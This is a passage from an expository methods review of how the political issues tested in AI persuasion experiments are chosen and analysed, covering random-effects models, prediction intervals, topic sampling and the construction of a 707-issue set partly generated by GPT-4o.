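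Simonsohn describes an experiment that used 20 pairs of stories to test whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret if the person acted intentionally. On average they did, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal that secret to get him help, which has little to do with punishing a wrong. A larger sample of stories might have made the average more precise without anyone noticing this other motive.

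Simonsohn is right that an average can hide a great deal, and his advice to plot the result for every stimulus would suit AI persuasion research well. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the paper behind his post, also proposes a systematic and reproducible way to choose stimuli, which would improve on most hand-picked lists of issues. But five carefully chosen issues are better suited to testing an explanation than to estimating how much AI moves opinion in general. The accuracy of a headline figure such as "6 points" as a general estimate depends heavily on whether the issues tested resemble the ones left out.

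### When one issue is enough

Sometimes researchers only need to show that an effect exists. If a chatbot reliably changes people's minds about foreign aid, then AI can change minds on at least one political issue, even if it fails to do so on the death penalty. Early experiments on AI persuasion could reasonably aim for this, because it wasn't yet clear that a language model could change anyone's political views.

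Choosing an issue with a large effect also greatly reduces the number of participants such an experiment needs. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8-point effect requires about 150 people in each group, while a 2-point effect requires about 2,450. Clifford and Rainey therefore defend deliberately choosing such an issue early in a research program. They cite an earlier study of party cues that used food irradiation because few people knew much about it and the parties had taken no clear stand. An unfamiliar issue like this also avoids participants who have already heard the arguments.

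A researcher who tests one or a few issues and claims that AI persuades people on most issues has to assume that the effects are usually in the same direction. This seems plausible, since AI beat the control group on both of Chen and colleagues' issues and there is no obvious reason why persuasive arguments would backfire on most others. But a food irradiation experiment would still be a poor guide to the size of the effect on gun control, because the assumption is only about direction.

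One issue is also enough when people care about that issue for its own sake. A campaign for the Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics wants to know whether a chatbot can change votes on psychedelics, and the average over 700 other issues would be less useful to it. The usual standard error is correct here because the campaign isn't generalizing to other issues. Similarly, testing one advertisement is enough for a campaign that only wants to know whether that advertisement works. It doesn't need to know which feature of the text is responsible unless it plans to write another.

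Precise single-issue experiments are still useful for later research on the typical effect, because each one gives a reliable estimate for one issue. Clifford and Rainey consider them a valuable foundation, but recommend that researchers eventually spend their money on studying more issues instead of running ever larger experiments on the same one. In their party-cue example, increasing the sample from 3,000 to 10,000 participants on one randomly chosen issue would reduce the standard error for the typical effect by only about 5 percent. Spreading the original 3,000 participants over ten randomly chosen issues would reduce it by more than half.

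## Treating issues as random effects

An experiment on ten issues produces ten treatment effects. To estimate the typical effect, researchers must average them and calculate a margin of error that allows for the choice of issues. They usually use a *hierarchical model*, which describes both how responses vary among people within each issue and how effects vary among issues within a population.

### The model

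Rainey and Clifford (2024), in *Topic Sampling @ SPSA 2024*, the slides of a conference talk, write the model in two parts. The first part describes person *i*, who deals with issue *j*:

*y*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + δⱼ*T*ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

The second part describes the population that the issues come from:

αⱼ ~ Normal(*a*, ω²), δⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²), correlation between αⱼ and δⱼ = ρ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- *y*ᵢⱼ is the person's final rating of the stance.
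- *T*ᵢⱼ is 1 if she got the message and 0 if she was in the control group.
- αⱼ is the control group's true average on issue *j*. This is the random intercept.
- δⱼ is the true treatment effect on issue *j*. This is the random slope.
- εᵢⱼ is the gap between her rating and the average for her group. It covers her politics, her mood and any slip of the slider, and its standard deviation is σ.
- *a* is the average of the intercepts across the population of issues, and ω is their standard deviation.
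- μ is the typical effect, and τ is the between-issue standard deviation.
- ρ shows whether issues with high agreement tend to have large or small effects.

In the earlier foreign aid example, the control group averaged 47 and the effect was 7 points. If a woman who talked with the AI gives a rating of 60, the first equation is 60 = 47 + 7 × 1 + 6, so her ε is 6. A ceiling effect would tend to make ρ negative, because agreement has less room to rise on stances that are already popular.

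Rainey and Clifford fit the model with lme4, a widely used R package, using the formula `y ~ treatment + (1 + treatment | topic_id)`. Inside the brackets, `1` lets the intercept vary by issue and `treatment` lets the slope vary by issue. Many papers print a formula like this, so readers can often check quickly for a random slope.

The numerical coding of the two groups also affects the scale of the estimates. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2016), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the intercept is the midpoint between the groups and the slope is half the treatment effect. A between-issue standard deviation of 2.32 points in the treatment effect would appear as 1.16 under this coding.

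The model assumes that the δⱼ follow a bell curve, but real issues might fall into two groups, one where opinions are easy to move and one where they are hard to move. Rainey and Clifford tested the model on four sets of effects with known true values, all with a typical effect of 0.36. In one set, the effects took only two values, with a standard deviation of 0.72. The model estimated a typical effect of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.67, and both 90 percent intervals contained the true values. It did worst when the effects didn't vary at all, estimating a standard deviation of 0.04 with an interval that started just above zero. A small τ in a published table may therefore mean no variation.

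### Partial pooling

The model also gives a better estimate for each separate issue. A researcher could take every issue's result at face value, or ignore the differences and give every issue the overall average. The hierarchical model chooses a point in between:

pooled estimate = *w* × issue's own estimate + (1 − *w*) × typical effect,

*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²),

where SE is the ordinary standard error for that issue. This is the same formula as the Bayesian account of how a person with a prior responds to a message. Here the typical effect is the prior and the issue's own data are the message.

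Suppose two issues both show an effect of 12 points, while the typical effect is 5.77 points and τ is 2.32, as in the single-message experiment. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the first issue, with 100 participants, has a standard error of 5 points. Its *w* is 5.4 / (5.4 + 25), or 0.18, and its pooled estimate is 6.9 points. The second issue, with 2,000 participants, has a standard error of 1.1 points, a *w* of 0.81 and a pooled estimate of 10.8 points. The model attributes most of the first issue's excess over the typical effect to chance, but only a small part of the second's.

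This correction is useful when an experiment spreads its participants thinly over many issues, because the largest raw effects will then mostly come from issues whose samples happened to overstate the effect. But the model also pulls an issue towards the average when its effect really is unusual. If a researcher knows in advance that an issue is different, perhaps because nobody has heard of it, she can include familiarity in the model, so that the estimate is pulled towards the average for unfamiliar issues instead.

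### Why a random intercept is not enough

Researchers often give issues a random intercept but no random slope. In the two hypothetical experiments below, each pair of numbers is the control group's average followed by the treated group's average.

| Issue | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 36 | 50, 52 |
| 2 | 50, 56 | 50, 56 |
| 3 | 70, 76 | 50, 60 |

The average effect is 6 points in both experiments. In experiment A, the issues differ only in their intercepts. Some stances are more popular than others, but the AI adds 6 points to each, so 6 is a good guess for a fourth issue. In experiment B, the intercepts are identical and the slopes differ, so the effect on a fourth issue could easily be 2 or 10.

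A model with only a random intercept is

*y*ᵢⱼ = αⱼ + μ*T*ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

The model has a single average effect, μ, for every issue and no τ for how much the effect varies between issues. This suits experiment A, but in experiment B the model has to treat differences between the issues' effects as part of ε, the variation between people, which averages out to almost nothing with enough people. The reported margin of error then shrinks towards zero, even though we can infer little about a fourth issue from three.

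The algebra is short. The effect on one issue is the treated average minus the control average, or (αⱼ + δⱼ) − αⱼ = δⱼ. The intercept cancels, so differences in popularity can't push the estimated effect up or down. With *N* people spread evenly over *K* issues, half of them in the control group, the standard error of the typical effect is

√(4σ²/*N* + τ²/*K*),

while the intercept-only model reports about √(4σ²/*N*). The standard deviation of the intercepts, ω, appears in neither.

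Suppose the typical effect is zero, but effects on individual issues vary around it with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. A team tests 10,000 people on ten random issues and fits a model with only random intercepts. It reports a standard error of 0.5 when the correct one is 0.89, and it wrongly finds a significant typical effect 27 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With 100,000 people and still ten issues, the false positive rate rises to 68 percent.

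Judd and colleagues show which kinds of variation affect the standard error in each type of experiment. In most AI persuasion experiments, every issue appears in both the treatment and control conditions, and each participant considers one issue in one condition. In this design, variation in the issues' slopes affects the standard error, but variation in their intercepts does not. Intercepts matter when the conditions use different issues. If an AI argues about five issues, humans argue about five others, and the researchers compare final ratings, the AI might seem more persuasive just because its five stances were more popular. If each person considers several issues, as in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, the model also needs an intercept for each person.

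Judd, Westfall and Kenny had already proposed models of this kind for social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In the later review, they give the example of a trial of a new depression treatment, where a researcher who ignores differences between therapists may find a significant benefit that disappears with other therapists. They suspect that this causes many failed replications.

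### An experiment with random intercepts

Hackenburg and colleagues used random intercepts for issue in both of their petition experiments. Their model for the second experiment predicts the outcome from the persuasion strategy, the person's earlier support for the petition and for the organization behind it, and a random intercept, `(1 | issue)`. The intercept allows more people to sign the petition on trees than the one on facial recognition, whether or not they have talked with a persuasive AI, but the model estimates one effect of each strategy for all eight petitions.

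Adding a random slope for petition would probably make little difference to the main result. In the first experiment, AI conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points, with a sampling error of at most about 1.4 points. With eight petitions, the effect would stop being statistically significant only if the true effects had a standard deviation of about 18 points or more across petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the results as fairly consistent across petitions, which makes such a large spread unlikely.

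The result for the clicking task is much more fragile. Participants who had talked with the AI made 2.3 more clicks to raise money, with a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of about 0.95 clicks. If the effect varied between petitions with a standard deviation of only 2 clicks, the standard error would rise to 1.18 and the effect would no longer be significant. The effect also lost significance in the leave-one-issue-out check when the petition on child poverty was removed.

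A leave-one-out check can easily look too reassuring, because removing one of *K* issues changes a simple average by only 1/(*K* − 1) of the difference between that issue's effect and the average. Suppose the average effect over eight petitions is 19.7 points and one petition's effect is 5.7. Leaving that petition out raises the average to 21.7. The change of 2 points seems small, although the petition's effect was 14 points below the average.

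The check does contain the information that an intercept-only model leaves out. Multiplying each change by *K* − 1 recovers each issue's distance from the average, and those distances show how much the effects vary. A statistical method called the *jackknife* does this in one step:

SE = √[((*K* − 1)/*K*) × Σ(estimate without issue *j* − average of these estimates)²].

For a simple average, the jackknife standard error equals the standard deviation of the *K* effects divided by √*K*. If researchers publish all their leave-one-out estimates, readers can therefore calculate a standard error that accounts for the choice of issues, even if the main model doesn't.

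The number of issues limits how many random slopes a model can estimate in practice. The second petition experiment had eight strategies and a control group. A full model would give each petition an intercept and eight slopes, which means estimating nine variances and 36 correlations. Eight petitions can't support 45 estimates. A simpler model could give each petition an intercept and one slope for talking with any persuasive AI, which means two variances and one correlation. That would be enough to estimate the headline effect, but not to rank the strategies.

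Statisticians disagree about how far to simplify a model's random effects. Psycholinguists call a model *maximal* if it includes every random effect that the design allows. In *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) argue that maximal models can reduce the chance of detecting real effects, and they prefer to keep only the random effects that the data support.

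Dropping the random slope for issues when a test finds no variation between them is safer in small experiments than in medium-sized ones. With 2,000 people, ten issues and a τ of 2.32, a standard test would fail to detect the variation nearly four times in five. If a researcher then dropped the slope, the 95 percent interval would still contain the typical effect about 90 percent of the time, because most of the error comes from variation between people. With 10,000 people, the test fails only one time in five, but dropping the slope then leaves an interval that contains the typical effect only about 73 percent of the time. Since researchers have good reason to expect persuasion to vary by issue, it seems better to keep the slope on the main treatment effect whatever the test shows.

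### The two-step analysis of ten issues

The analysis of the single-message experiment, for example, allows effects to vary by issue. The study's preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), describes two steps.

First, they estimated each message's effect separately by comparing its readers with the control group for the same issue, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. These estimates are very noisy. With an average of 27 readers per message and about 520 people in each control group, the standard error for one message is about 5 points, nearly as large as the average effect.

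Second, they combined the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis, a method originally developed for combining separate studies. In simplified form, it treats each estimate as a sum:

estimate = μ + β*x* + issue + model + message + error.

Here *x* is the logarithm of the language model's size, measured from its average, so μ is the effect for a model of average size and β is the gain from a larger one. The next three terms are random effects with their own standard deviations, and the error is the noise already known from the first step. (The full version also lets β differ by issue, which matters for comparisons between models.)

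The term "random intercept" can mislead here. The outcome in this analysis is already a treatment effect, so a random intercept for issue lets that effect differ by issue, as a random slope does in a model of people's ratings. Two papers can therefore both report random intercepts for issue when only one has allowed persuasion to vary by issue.

The second step must also account for shared control groups. All the messages on foreign aid, for example, are compared with the same 520 or so people. If those people happen to rate the stance a point too low, every message on foreign aid will look a point too persuasive. The control average for one issue has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Ignoring the shared control groups would count this error as real variation between issues and raise the estimate of τ from 2.32 to about 2.6. Hackenburg and colleagues prevented this by specifying in the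 meta-analysis how strongly the errors within each issue were correlated.

The published version has the same estimates as the preprint:

| Quantity | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect, μ | 5.77 | 4.07 to 7.48 |
| Standard deviation across messages | 3.42 | 2.86 to 3.98 |
| Standard deviation across issues, τ | 2.32 | 1.21 to 4.41 |
| Standard deviation across language models | 0.98 | 0.11 to 1.77 |

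The interval for the average implies a standard error of about 0.87. Adding up the separate sources of error gives almost the same number, if answers again have a standard deviation of 25:

| Source of error | Calculation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 issues | 2.32² / 10 | 0.54 |
| 5,196 control participants | 25² / 5,196 | 0.12 |
| 24 language models | 0.98² / 24 | 0.04 |
| 19,487 readers of AI messages | 25² / 19,487 | 0.03 |
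| 720 messages | 3.42² / 720 | 0.02 |
| Total | | 0.75 |

The square root of 0.75 is 0.87. The ten issues contribute over 70 percent of the squared error. Messages vary more than issues do, but there were 720 of them, so their differences nearly average out.

The table also shows that doubling the number of issues would have reduced the standard error more than recruiting ten times as many participants. Ten times as many participants would have reduced it from 0.87 to about 0.78. Twenty issues instead of ten, with the same number of participants and messages, would have reduced it to about 0.69. If Hackenburg and colleagues had left out the issue term, their interval would have run from about 4.9 to 6.7, roughly half its actual width.

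### How much error the choice of issues adds

The part of the standard error that comes from the choice of issues is τ/√*K*. With τ at 2.32 points, it falls like this:

| Number of issues | Standard error from issues alone | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | ±4.5 |
| 3 | 1.3 | ±2.6 |
| 10 | 0.7 | ±1.4 |
| 30 | 0.4 | ±0.8 |
| 100 | 0.2 | ±0.5 |
| 700 | 0.1 | ±0.2 |

These figures exclude any error in measuring the effect on each issue. With one issue, the margin is almost as large as the average effect of 5.77, but with 700 issues, the choice of issues hardly matters, provided that they resemble the population of interest.

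The table depends on τ, which is very uncertain because it is estimated from only ten issues. The published interval is 1.21 to 4.41 points. Using ten issues would add a standard error of 0.4 points if τ were at the lower end of that interval and 1.4 if it were at the upper end. Even if Hackenburg and colleagues had measured each issue's effect without error, ten issues would have given an interval for τ of about 1.6 to 4.2. Fifty issues with the same spread would narrow it to 1.9 to 2.9, while three would widen it to 1.2 to 14.6.

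Because τ is uncertain, we also can't tell from the ten issues whether AI messages would fail almost never or fairly often. If effects are normally distributed around 5.77 and τ is 2.32, the average message would have no effect or backfire on fewer than 1 percent of issues. If τ is 4.41, that would happen on nearly 10 percent.

Using this estimate of τ for another study adds more uncertainty, because the 2.32 points come from short messages about American policies. A long conversation that moves people twice as far might also double the differences between issues, or it might reduce them by supplying new facts even on familiar subjects.

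### The average issue and the next issue

The interval from 4.07 to 7.48 points is a *confidence interval* for the average effect across issues. Predicting the effect on one new issue from the same population requires a *prediction interval*. Readers can easily confuse the two and conclude that AI messages will move people by 4 to 7 points on the next issue.

A rough 95 percent prediction interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 times τ:

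5.77 ± 1.96 × 2.32 = 1.2 to 10.3 points.

A new issue's true effect therefore lies roughly between 1 and 10 points. A more careful calculation adds the uncertainty in the average itself, and uses a multiplier of 2.26 because there are only ten issues:

5.77 ± 2.26 × √(2.32² + 0.87²) = 0.2 to 11.4 points.

In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues drew a prediction interval as a shaded band behind the lines for the ten issues. The average effect and its confidence interval are much easier to quote, but they don't show that the effect on a new issue might be close to zero.

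Adding issues narrows the interval around the average much more than it narrows the prediction interval. With 700 issues, the choice of issues would add only 0.2 points on either side of the average, but the prediction interval would still run from about 1.2 to 10.3. Its width reflects real differences between issues, which more data won't remove, so a researcher can narrow it only by learning why the issues differ. If familiarity explained half of the variance between issues, τ among equally familiar issues would fall to 2.32 × √0.5, or 1.6 points, and the prediction interval for an issue of known familiarity would be about 6.4 points wide instead of 9.1.

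Both intervals describe an average over many messages. A campaign that asks one language model of average size for one message on a new issue must also allow for variation between models and messages. The combined standard deviation is √(2.32² + 0.98² + 3.42²), or 4.2 points, giving a range from about −2.6 to 14.1. About one such message in eleven would have no effect or move people the wrong way. A regulator estimating the effect of AI messages on public opinion across many issues should use the confidence interval, but a campaign deciding whether to commission that single message should use this wider range.

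### Issues that nobody drew at random

All of these calculations treat the issues as a random sample from a population. But Hackenburg and colleagues chose their ten stances by hand, partly because persuasion had worked on them before, so the stances may not represent any clear population. If they don't, τ describes only the spread of effects across an arbitrary list, and the wider interval has no clear meaning either.

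The objection is right about bias. In the earlier hypothetical pool of 24 issues, the typical effect was 5 points, but the 15 issues that passed the filter averaged 6.8. The filter also reduced the standard deviation from 3 points to 2.4. A random-effects analysis of those 15 issues, each measured perfectly, would give an interval from about 5.6 to 8.0, which excludes the true typical effect of 5. Random effects account for chance differences between the chosen issues and the rest, but can't correct for a selection rule that favors large effects. The rule may also make the interval too narrow.

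Dropping the bell-curve assumption doesn't solve the problem. Clifford and Rainey's *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* describes a second estimator of the typical effect that needs no hierarchical model and is unbiased under the design's assumptions. One of these is that researchers drew the issues at random, so this estimator would also give 6.8 points for the filtered pool.

Treating hand-picked issues as fixed effects, as critics sometimes recommend, gives a correct margin of error for the average across those issues. For a general claim about AI persuasion, however, the random-effects interval is already too optimistic, and the fixed-effects interval is worse. Neither corrects for the bias from hand-picking issues, and the fixed-effects interval also leaves out ordinary variation between issues.

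The participants in the single-message experiment were not a random sample either. They were online volunteers who leaned liberal, Democratic and female. Researchers still calculate sampling error as if such participants were a random sample, and then discuss separately how the volunteers might differ from the public. They could treat issues the same way.

One weakness of the comparison is that Hackenburg and colleagues can cite research showing that experiments on volunteers give results close to those on representative samples, but there is far less evidence of this kind for issues. In the first British conversation experiment, GPT-4o had nearly the same effect on ten selected stances as on a much wider set. This is some evidence, but it is only one result, and Hackenburg and colleagues had selected the ten stances for moderate support rather than for past success.

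Another reply is to define the population by how the issues were chosen. The ten stances can represent American policy issues that attract public interest, on which neither party's average is extreme and earlier arguments have shifted opinion. A random-effects estimate for that population is meaningful, as long as the researchers describe the population this way and don't call the estimate the effect of AI on political opinion.

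When survey statisticians can't draw people at random, they may model how answers depend on traits such as age and education, then predict the answers of the people they missed. A researcher could similarly model how the treatment effect depends on an issue's familiarity, party gap and starting support, and predict it for every issue on a long public list. This works only if those features capture the relevant differences between chosen and unchosen issues. It also takes many more than ten issues, because the model has to estimate an average and the effects of three features.

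### When the listed issues are the whole target

Fixed effects are the right choice when researchers don't want to generalize beyond the listed issues. Suppose voters in a state face 12 ballot measures, and a newspaper wants to know how far a chatbot could shift votes on the average measure. If researchers test all 12, there are no other measures to be uncertain about, and the only remaining error comes from the participants.

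Testing some of the measures is an intermediate case. If researchers draw *K* of *M* issues at random, the error from the choice of issues is

(τ/√*K*) × √(1 − *K*/*M*).

With τ at 2.32 points, testing six of the 12 measures adds a standard error of about 0.7 points, and testing all 12 adds none. When *M* is very large, the second factor is close to 1 and the formula becomes τ/√*K*. The same experiment can need different margins of error for different readers. An organization that runs all eight petitions used in one of the petition experiments can treat them as fixed, but a reader interested in petitions generally can't.

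Researchers can treat issues as fixed without assuming that the effect is equal on all of them. A good fixed-effects model estimates a separate effect for each issue, and the researcher then chooses whether to weight the issues equally or by how often people actually discuss them with the chatbot.

Reporting a separate effect for each issue is also safest when an experiment has only two or three issues, even if the researchers want to generalize. With three random issues, 1,000 people on each and a true τ of 2.32 points, common estimation methods will estimate τ as exactly zero more than a quarter of the time. When that happens, the random slope adds nothing to the standard error, even though it is still in the formula, and the interval is as narrow as it would be with random intercepts alone.

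## Drawing many issues from a defined population

Random-effects models assume that the issues were drawn at random, but in most experiments a researcher picked them. In *Generalizing survey experiments using topic sampling*, Clifford, Leeper and Rainey (2024) propose a design that meets this assumption, which they call *topic sampling*. Researchers define a population of issues, draw some of them at random and run the same experiment on each. Clifford and colleagues tested the design on party cues, without AI, but an AI persuasion experiment can follow the same steps.

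### From a year of polls to 48 policies

1. Define the population. Clifford and colleagues chose the policies that American pollsters asked about in 2016. They avoided later years because their archive was still adding polls from 2017.
2. Build a list. They searched the Roper database, an archive of opinion polls, for questions containing words such as "favor", "oppose", "should" and "support". Their checks suggested that these words caught virtually every question about a policy.
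3. Remove duplicates. Two questions about the same policy in different words count as one. Otherwise a policy that pollsters asked about ten times would have ten times the chance of selection.
4. Draw at random. They drew 48 policies.
5. Fix the wording and the side. One template can serve for every policy. In an example from Rainey and Clifford, people read that there has been some debate about marijuana legalization lately, and that Democrats are more likely to favor it and Republicans to oppose it. A second example has the same sentences about importing drugs from Canada, with the parties reversed.
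6. Assign people. Every issue needs its own treatment group and control group, and chance decides who goes where.
7. Analyze the results with a hierarchical model.

Step 5 requires judgment even after a random draw, because somebody has to decide which party favors each policy. Clifford and colleagues checked their decisions against the opinions of participants who saw no cue. Democrats and Republicans differed significantly in the expected direction on 77 percent of the policies and didn't differ significantly on the rest. In an AI persuasion experiment, the researcher has to choose which side the AI argues for. Tossing a coin for each issue would stop her from favoring the side toward which opinions have more room to move.

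For step 7, Clifford and Rainey suggest reporting the standard deviation of the effects across issues, the effect on each issue, and perhaps how the effects depend on features of the issues. The hierarchical model performed well when they tested it on the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a *megastudy* that compared many treatments in one large experiment.

Clifford and colleagues also want researchers to describe how they will draw issues in their preregistration, the public plan they file before collecting data, just as they would describe how they recruit participants. Otherwise, a researcher who dislikes her 48 issues could draw another 48 without disclosing it.

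A defined population also makes it clearer how to repeat an experiment. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends that a replication use new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them. If the original stances were drawn from a list, a second team can draw new ones from the same list, but it's hard to say which stances would be comparable to ten picked by hand.

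The list goes out of date. About 40 percent of the 48 policies appeared again in polls from 2019, which Clifford and colleagues read as considerable stability. But most did not, so a typical effect for the issues of 2016 may be a poor estimate for those of 2019. Polls also leave out policies that pollsters didn't think were worth asking about, so the least familiar policies are probably missing.

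### How much party cues varied

The effect of a party cue varied considerably between policies. From this experiment, Clifford and Rainey estimated a between-issue standard deviation of about 3 points out of 100. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of them lie within about 6 points of the mean, and the effects for two randomly chosen policies differ by 3.4 points on average.

The variation was also partly predictable. Clifford and colleagues estimated how aware people already were of the parties' positions on each policy. A party cue should have its largest effects on policies where few people know these positions, because it tells more people something new. This is the pretreatment problem again, but with 48 policies researchers can check whether awareness and effect size are correlated. With only two, they can't separate the effect of awareness from that of any other difference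 between the policies.

Much of the disagreement between studies of party cues may come from researchers having studied different policies. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, Tappin (2023) reanalyzed earlier data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. He estimated that effects vary between issues one third to two thirds as much as they vary between published studies.

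A correlation across issues can't show why the effects differ, because little-known policies may also be more technical or less moral. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and McKay, 2026) tested two possible causes directly. According to a summary in the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about the policy, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. This supports information as one cause of the variation, at least for party cues. The result may not carry over to an AI's arguments, because they supply information themselves.

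### How many issues to draw

Rainey and Clifford recommend using about 25 to 50 issues and 20 to 50 percent more respondents than in a single-issue experiment. The extra respondents offset the error that comes from sampling issues. The formula for the standard error of the typical effect, √(4σ²/*N* + τ²/*K*), gives a similar increase. With the party-cue values, a single-issue experiment on 3,000 people estimates the effect on its one issue with a standard error of 0.068. Estimating the typical effect with the same precision takes about 4,150 people with 25 random issues (38 percent more) or about 3,480 with 50 (16 percent more).

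The next table shows why there is little reason to use many more than 50 issues if only the typical effect matters. It assumes 6,000 participants, half of them in the control group, with a standard deviation of 25 points between people and 2.32 points between issues.

| Issues | People per issue | Standard error, typical effect | Standard error, effect on one issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
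| 25 | 240 | 0.79 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 120 | 0.72 | 4.6 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.65 | 15.8 |

Increasing the number of issues from 10 to 50 reduces the error in the estimate of the typical effect by about a quarter. A further increase to 600 reduces it by only another tenth and makes the estimate for any single issue useless.

Adding people while keeping the same few issues eventually stops helping altogether. Suppose a weak message has a typical effect of 2 points. The chance of detecting it, known as the experiment's *power*, levels off at a maximum that depends on the number of issues:

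| Participants | 5 issues | 10 issues | 25 issues | 50 issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 41% | 62% | 83% | 92% |
| 100,000 | 48% | 76% | 98% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 49% | 78% | 99% | over 99% |

With five issues, a team that recruited everyone in the country would still miss the effect about half the time. (These figures assume that the team knows τ. If it has to estimate τ from five issues, it will do worse.)

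Explaining why effects differ across issues takes more issues than estimating the average effect, because each issue then counts as only one data point. Suppose familiarity correlates with the treatment effect at −0.5 across issues. Researchers would need about 29 issues for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation, even if they measured every effect perfectly. For a correlation of −0.3, they would need about 85. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects of this kind could take more than 100 stimuli. That many would tire any participant, so the paper considers *planned missingness*, in which each person sees only some of the stimuli. Most AI persuasion experiments already use an extreme version of this, with each person discussing a single issue.

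### The case for choosing instead of drawing

In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis disagree with this approach. They want researchers to choose stimuli that help explain an effect, whether or not those stimuli resemble the ones left out. They also criticize earlier methods papers for saying little about how to choose stimuli, as if any set were a random sample. That criticism is fair for most AI persuasion experiments, but it doesn't apply to topic sampling, which specifies the list of topics and how they are drawn from it.

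They also object that averages can hide effects that run in different directions. Simonsohn reanalyzes a study in which 105 students picked partners for a task from photographs. The original researchers concluded that an expansive "power pose" made no difference to how often students picked Black partners, who were chosen 22 or 23 percent of the time in either pose. But pose significantly affected how often students picked about half of the individual partners. They picked one partner 47 percent of the time in a closed pose and 13 percent in an expansive one. A chatbot whose average effect across 48 issues was zero might likewise be moving people strongly on most of them, in different directions.

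Plotting every issue can make chance differences look real, so Simonsohn's plots show how much spread to expect from chance. If 48 issues have 100 participants each and the true effect is the same on all of them, the standard error for each issue is 5 points, and the largest estimate will typically be about 11 points above the average. A reader who saw only the raw ranking would look for explanations of a difference that was due to chance.

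The two camps are closer on how to choose stimuli. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis propose a procedure called Mix-and-Match, which draws a *stratified* sample by sorting the possible stimuli into groups and taking some from each. This would suit issues well. If a list has 90 obscure issues and 10 prominent ones, a simple random draw of 20 will contain no prominent issues about one time in ten. A researcher who draws 10 from each group can compare the two groups properly, and she can still estimate the typical effect across the list by giving the obscure group nine times the weight of the prominent one. This works only if she draws at random within each group, because the weights can't correct for picking the clearest or most interesting issues.

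### A message for any stance

Topic sampling was easy in research on party cues because a cue takes one sentence, and changing the issue means changing a few words. Persuasion research needs new arguments for each issue. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand needed 48 persuasive messages to study 24 issues, and having to produce good messages on hundreds of issues would have deterred most researchers.

A language model removes most of the work of writing messages for each issue. The researcher writes one set of instructions with a gap for the stance, and the model generates arguments for whichever stance she inserts. Hackenburg and colleagues used the same few persuasion strategies, such as telling stories and citing facts, for every stance in their British experiments. The same instruction to give the most compelling evidence can be used for flood defenses or prison reform. The model can also converse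 with participants, which a fixed text cannot do.

The quality of the arguments may still vary between issues. A model's training data probably contains far more about hospital waiting lists than about competition among water companies, so some of the variation in results between issues will reflect the training data. Researchers who want to predict what chatbots will do in practice can leave this variation in, because real chatbots have the same gaps. But it is a confound for researchers studying how easily public opinion changes, and it may change with the next model.

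### How Hackenburg and colleagues built 707 issues

The first ten stances in the British conversation experiments came from YouGov polls. Hackenburg and colleagues chose them to cover different policy areas, to have moderate initial support and to balance liberal and conservative positions. They classed four as leaning towards Labour, four as leaning towards the Conservatives and two as neutral. One stance was that the U.K. should pay for drugs that may slow Alzheimer's disease, and another was that it should let police use live facial recognition in public.

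They then built a much larger set in two parts. For the first, they scraped all 611 issue topics publicly available on YouGov's website and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, remove three kinds:

- topics not relevant to current British politics;
- topics so specific to Britain that they would make no sense in, for example, the United States;
- topics that named individual people.

That left 384 stances. For the second part, the researchers listed 15 areas of British politics, such as healthcare, immigration and transport. GPT-4o produced six sub-topics for each area and four stances for each sub-topic, two liberal and two conservative. This gave 15 × 6 × 4 = 360 more stances, bringing the total to 744. The researchers then read through the list and cut 47 stances that were irrelevant, unclear, inappropriate or awkwardly phrased. The remaining 697, plus the original ten, make 707.

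Hackenburg and colleagues kept everything that passed the filters rather than drawing a random sample from a larger list. The only random step was assigning stances to participants.

### What population is that?

The YouGov part has a fairly clear population, namely the topics that one British pollster covers and that would also make sense abroad. The second filter suits researchers who want results that apply in other countries, but it removes disputes peculiar to Britain. The part written by GPT-4o brings some of these back, since its sub-topics include NHS waiting times, council tax reform and devolution, so a uniquely British issue could fail the filter as a YouGov topic and still enter the set.

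It's much harder to name a population for the other 360 stances. GPT-4o wrote them when asked for policy positions under 15 headings, and it might write different ones if asked again. It may favor positions that appear often in its training data, for which it can also produce plenty of arguments. GPT-4o was also one of the persuaders in these experiments. If models can easily argue for the stances that a model would generate, the machine-written half could overstate the typical effect. Comparing the average effect in the two halves would be a simple check.

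With so many issues, the source of the list matters more than its length. If effects vary between issues with a standard deviation of 2.32 points, sampling 697 issues at random would add a standard error of only 0.09 points to the average effect. But if the list misses a fifth of the issues in British politics, and AI moves people 3 points less on those, the average would be 0.6 points too high, about seven times that standard error. Adding another 700 issues from the same sources would not reduce this bias.

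The set is still a reasonable choice for the experiments' main purpose, which was to compare models and methods of persuasion, and it covers far more of politics than any ten stances could. But the average across the set is best described as the effect on a broad, filtered list of policy positions, which is a more precise description than "British political issues".

### Overlapping issues and uneven wording

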